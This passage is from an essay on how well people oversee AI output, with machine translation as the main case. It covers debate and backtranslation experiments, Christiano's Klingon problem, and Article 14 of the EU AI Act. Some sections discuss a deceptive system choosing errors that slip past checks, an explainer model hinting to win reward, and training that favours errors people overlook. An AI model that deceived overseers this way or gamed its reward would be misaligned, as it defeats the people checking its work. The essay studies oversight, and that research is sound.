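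Guessing would be correct 50% of the time, so 53 correct out of 92 is not clearly better than chance. When Carro and colleagues also included people who had read a debate before a group discussion, accuracy was 61.3%. It was 74% among those who were at least 75% confident, so people's confidence after a debate gave some indication of whether they were right.

The comparison also makes debate look better than it should, because few people would use an adviser that was wrong half the time. In Recchia and colleagues' first experiment, the model chose its own answer and was right three times out of four. Reading arguments for both answers first didn't improve overall accuracy, but it helped people when the model was wrong.

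Material for comparison also has to be useful. Half of the freelancers in the second experiment got a list of questions from GPT-4 to guide their research, and they did no better than the others. Experts thought that only about 40% of the questions would lead a non-expert to useful research. A question-answer table for a translation also supplies the answers, so the sender only has to compare them.

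### People confirm good output better than they catch bad

Ki and colleagues found that people were better at recognising good translations than bad ones. The gap was larger in Recchia and colleagues' first experiment. Each of the 192 participants got one question that the model had originally answered wrong, and 72 of them (38%) still answered it correctly. Since overall accuracy was 71%, participants must have answered correctly about 82% of the time when the model was right.

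Even the 38% overstates how well people caught errors. In 20 of the 72 cases, the chatbot had switched to the right answer during the conversation. In 40 cases, about a fifth of the wrong answers, people got the model to contradict itself or worked out the right answer by questioning it in different ways.

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern on harder questions in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*. They showed people the two answers that OpenAI's GPT-5-mini ranked as most likely, with an explanation of each. On questions where the model's confidence was low, this raised people's accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's own 37.7%. Accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points where the model was right but by only 5.3 points where it was wrong, and the smaller rise could be due to chance.

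Users may be better at confirming good translations than at catching bad ones partly because they are inclined to approve. Someone who approves every translation will confirm all the good ones and catch none of the bad. Physicians who used backtranslation seem to have been less inclined to approve, probably because a wrong drug instruction can kill a patient.

A better measure is the difference between how often people approve good output and how often they approve bad output:

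| | Approved good | Approved bad | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chatbot answers, first experiment | 82% | 62% | 20 points |
| Spanish translations, no aid | 73% | 49% | 24 points |
| Spanish translations, backtranslation | 81% | 38% | 43 points |

The tasks are too different to compare exactly, but the table shows that the right aid can help people approve more good output and less bad output.

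People can miss an error because the check doesn't reveal it or because they use the check badly. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) treats these two failures as having separate rates. If a backtranslation reveals 70% of errors and a tired doctor notices 80% of those, she catches 56% of all errors. A backtranslation that revealed every error would raise this only to 80%.

### With no alternative, people approve anyway

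The caregiver who used Google Translate for her daughter's toothache had no interpreter, and her doubts didn't change what she did. Oversight experiments provide little evidence about whether doubt changes what people do, because participants usually have to choose an answer. Jain and colleagues let raters say that they couldn't confidently assess a sentence, but counted that response as a mistake.

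The threshold rule suggests that the same thing will happen with other AI output. A shop owner who can't afford a programmer may reasonably accept a program that a bank would reject, because otherwise she would have no booking system. A warning about bugs would help her less than having someone she could afford to call for help.

Competition can also take away a person's alternatives. In *Unsupervised translation as a safety problem*, Christiano (2020) imagines a model that recommends a business plan based on an intuition. People who reject such advice may fall behind competitors who accept it, but those who accept it may be able to oversee the model only by waiting to see what happens.

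### Christiano's Klingon problem

The main example in Christiano's essay is translating Klingon, the alien language from *Star Trek*. Suppose we have plenty of text in English and in Klingon, but no translations between them and nobody who knows both. A language model trained on all this text learns to write both languages fluently. It has probably learned enough about what Klingon words mean to translate them, but we still need a way to train it to give us its best translation.

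A common way to train models is to have people rate their answers. That fails here, because someone who doesn't know Klingon can't tell which of two English translations is better. The model could learn to produce whichever version sounds more convincing.

Debate doesn't obviously solve the problem either. Suppose one AI claims that *qapla* means "great success" and another that it means "minor success". They could point to sentences that contain the word, but each sentence is only weak evidence, and the judge would need to understand the other words in it. The AIs might also be unable to cite the best evidence, just as a fluent Spanish speaker can't list all the conversations that taught them what a word means.

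Christiano's "vague hope" is to train a second model to explain Klingon phrases in English. A person would use its explanations to guess the next word in a Klingon text, and the model would get a reward when the guess was right. We could check the guesses without knowing Klingon, because the text contains the next word. The person would then use the same explanations to judge translations.

But one reader of the essay pointed out that the second model could earn its reward by hinting at the next word without explaining the text. Backtranslation has a similar weakness, which let the wrong Spanish for "re-staging" pass the test. Christiano acknowledges that the plan depends on ruling out false explanations, and that there was no credible way to do this.

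The essay's argument extends to anything a model has learned from more evidence than a person could review. A model might use patterns in thousands of disputes to predict that a contract clause will cause trouble. It might be right but unable to give a lawyer a reason she could check.

### Where the comparison with translation fails

Bilingual people can check real translations, though Christiano's example deliberately leaves them out. With their help, we can measure how often Azure gets Somali wrong and whether an aid helps. Lawyers and programmers can do the same for much of today's AI output. Oversight becomes harder when no expert can supply the right answer, because people then can't estimate the error rate. Sandwiching experiments have the same limit, because they need someone who knows the answers.

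Oversight may also get worse as models improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites work from 2025 that tested four oversight games, including debate and a search for hidden flaws in code. In all four, the overseer succeeded less often as the system became stronger. In translation, by contrast, a stronger system usually just leaves fewer errors for a bilingual reviewer to find.

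Google Translate doesn't choose its errors to get past a doctor. A system that was trying to deceive its overseer might. In the earlier example, 8% of sentences were wrong, and one that passed the check had about a 3% chance of being wrong. If the check missed every error but still flagged 15% of the good sentences, that chance would be about 9%:

0.08 / (0.08 + 0.92 × 0.85) ≈ 0.09

A clean result would then be slightly worse news than no check at all, because the check would flag only good sentences.

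The evidence on deception is limited but not reassuring. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* notes that when researchers had human advisers argue for wrong answers, many of the judges' mistakes came from advisers obscuring the evidence. Xu and colleagues found that dividing questions into smaller parts helped with reading comprehension but not with detecting deception. A system can also mislead people without intending to, because if developers reward it whenever a person approves its work, training can favour errors that people overlook.

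Translation is also easier to oversee than most code and contracts because it has a fixed standard. The output should mean what the source means. By contrast, a shop owner may ask for "a booking system" without saying whether customers can cancel, so the program could do everything she asked and still not be what she needed.

| | Standard for the work | Who or what can check it |
| --- | --- | --- |
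| Translation | The source text | Bilingual people |
| Code | Often an incomplete request | Programmers, and tests of how it runs |
| Contract | What the client wants to achieve | Lawyers, and in a dispute a court |
| Formal proof | The stated theorem | A proof-checking program |

Formal proofs are in some ways easier to oversee than translations, because software can verify every step. Code is also easier if its faults appear in use, but hidden faults make it harder. A user can adapt backtranslation to code by asking a different model, which hasn't seen the original request, to describe what the program does, and then comparing the description with what she wanted. None of the experiments above tested this, and a description could leave out a security flaw just as a backtranslation can hide an error.

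### Article 14 and the human overseer

Many laws assume that a person can catch an AI system's mistakes. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, override it, stop it, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. These obligations were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them.

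An official who doesn't know Pashto can't judge a Pashto translation directly, whatever the interface. The organisation would have to find someone who knows the language or give the official a check that doesn't require knowing it. For some uses of facial recognition and similar technology, Article 14 requires two competent people to confirm a match separately. A second person wouldn't solve the problem for translation if neither could read the original.

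The Act may not apply to much of this translation. It treats many AI systems that assess asylum applications as high-risk, but exempts some that only do preparatory work. Its preamble gives the translation of initial documents as an example and describes the likely impact of such tasks as very low. Yet a preparatory translation seems to have decided the outcome for the Afghan woman whose "I" became "we".

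Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies and argues that people mostly can't do the oversight these policies expect, and that the policies give governments cover to use flawed systems. Green would require agencies to show that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision and that their form of oversight works. The public could then review this evidence before an agency used the system.

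The translation experiments partly support the first criticism. Unaided participants often accepted bad Spanish translations. But backtranslation helped them, and Jain and colleagues' raters improved on an AI that was more accurate than they were. People can be useful overseers in some tasks with some aids, so it makes sense to require a test before relying on them.

One reply to Green is that people in these roles do more than correct errors. Crootof, Kaminski and Price argue in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) that a person may also be there to take responsibility or to protect the dignity of those affected. An asylum official who can't read Pashto can still listen when an applicant disputes a sentence, and call an interpreter. But if the official is there mainly to take responsibility, she may get the blame for an error she had no way to see.

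In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, Laux (2023) accepts that overseers are often unreliable and proposes designing institutions on the assumption that they will fail. A translation office could apply this by mixing a few known bad translations into the ordinary work and counting how many of them staff approve. The office could then see whether its oversight works without waiting for a patient to be harmed.

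### Four ways to decide

An organisation can let users decide which AI output to rely on, leave that to an automated check, have an expert review a sample, or ban the use altogether. Suppose it has 1,000 translated sentences, of which 80 are wrong. Users share good and bad sentences at the same rates as unaided people in the Spanish experiment, and the automated check has the invented error rates used above. The expert reads a random 100 sentences and removes the bad ones, and the organisation shares everything else. Each good sentence shared adds 1 point, and the last three columns show the total if each bad one shared subtracts 1, 10 or 50.

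| Arrangement | Good sent | Bad sent | Cost 1 | Cost 10 | Cost 50 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| User decides | 674 | 39 | 635 | 284 | −1,276 |
| Automated check decides | 782 | 24 | 758 | 542 | −418 |
| Expert samples | 920 | 72 | 848 | 200 | −2,680 |
| Rule bars the use | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With these numbers, sampling is best if the penalty for a bad sentence is below about 3 points, the automated check is best between about 3 and 33, and a ban is best above that. The table leaves out the cost of the expert's time and assumes that a ban leaves people with nothing. If a ban gets them a professional translation instead, it could be the best choice at a much lower penalty.

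Letting users decide is never the best option in the table, but users often know things that a check doesn't take into account, such as whether an interpreter is free. Aids like backtranslation also improve their decisions. Combining votes may help when several people can judge the same output. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, group accuracy by majority vote rose from 43% before a debate to 63% after it, and discussion among the judges brought no further gain.

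Automated checks are fast and don't get tired, but they share some of the blind spots of the systems they check. When Carro and colleagues used AI models as judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, which could be chance. Newer models have replaced both and may do better.

A check can also pass difficult cases to a person, as Jain and colleagues' fact-checker did, but this works well only if the check's confidence reflects how likely it is to be right. Xu and colleagues tried the same approach with GPT-5-mini, whose confidence was much the same for right and wrong answers. Sending cases to people raised accuracy by only 0.4 points, from 68.9% to 69.3%. Choosing perfectly which cases to send would have added 8.9 points.

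Reviewing a sample catches few errors, but unlike the other arrangements, it shows how common they are. If the expert finds 8 bad sentences in 100, the true rate is probably between about 4% and 15%. If she finds none, it could still be as high as 3%, which is too high for drug doses. Random sampling is also harder to evade than a fixed check, because a deceptive system can't predict which outputs the expert will read. Sampling requires an expert who can recognise the errors, so it would not work for Christiano's Klingon.

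A ban is the simplest policy in theory, but staff may evade it. It makes most sense when an error could be catastrophic and the decision can wait. For example, a court can wait for an interpreter before accepting a disputed confession, and a company can keep an AI-written change out of a hospital's drug pumps until an engineer has reviewed it.
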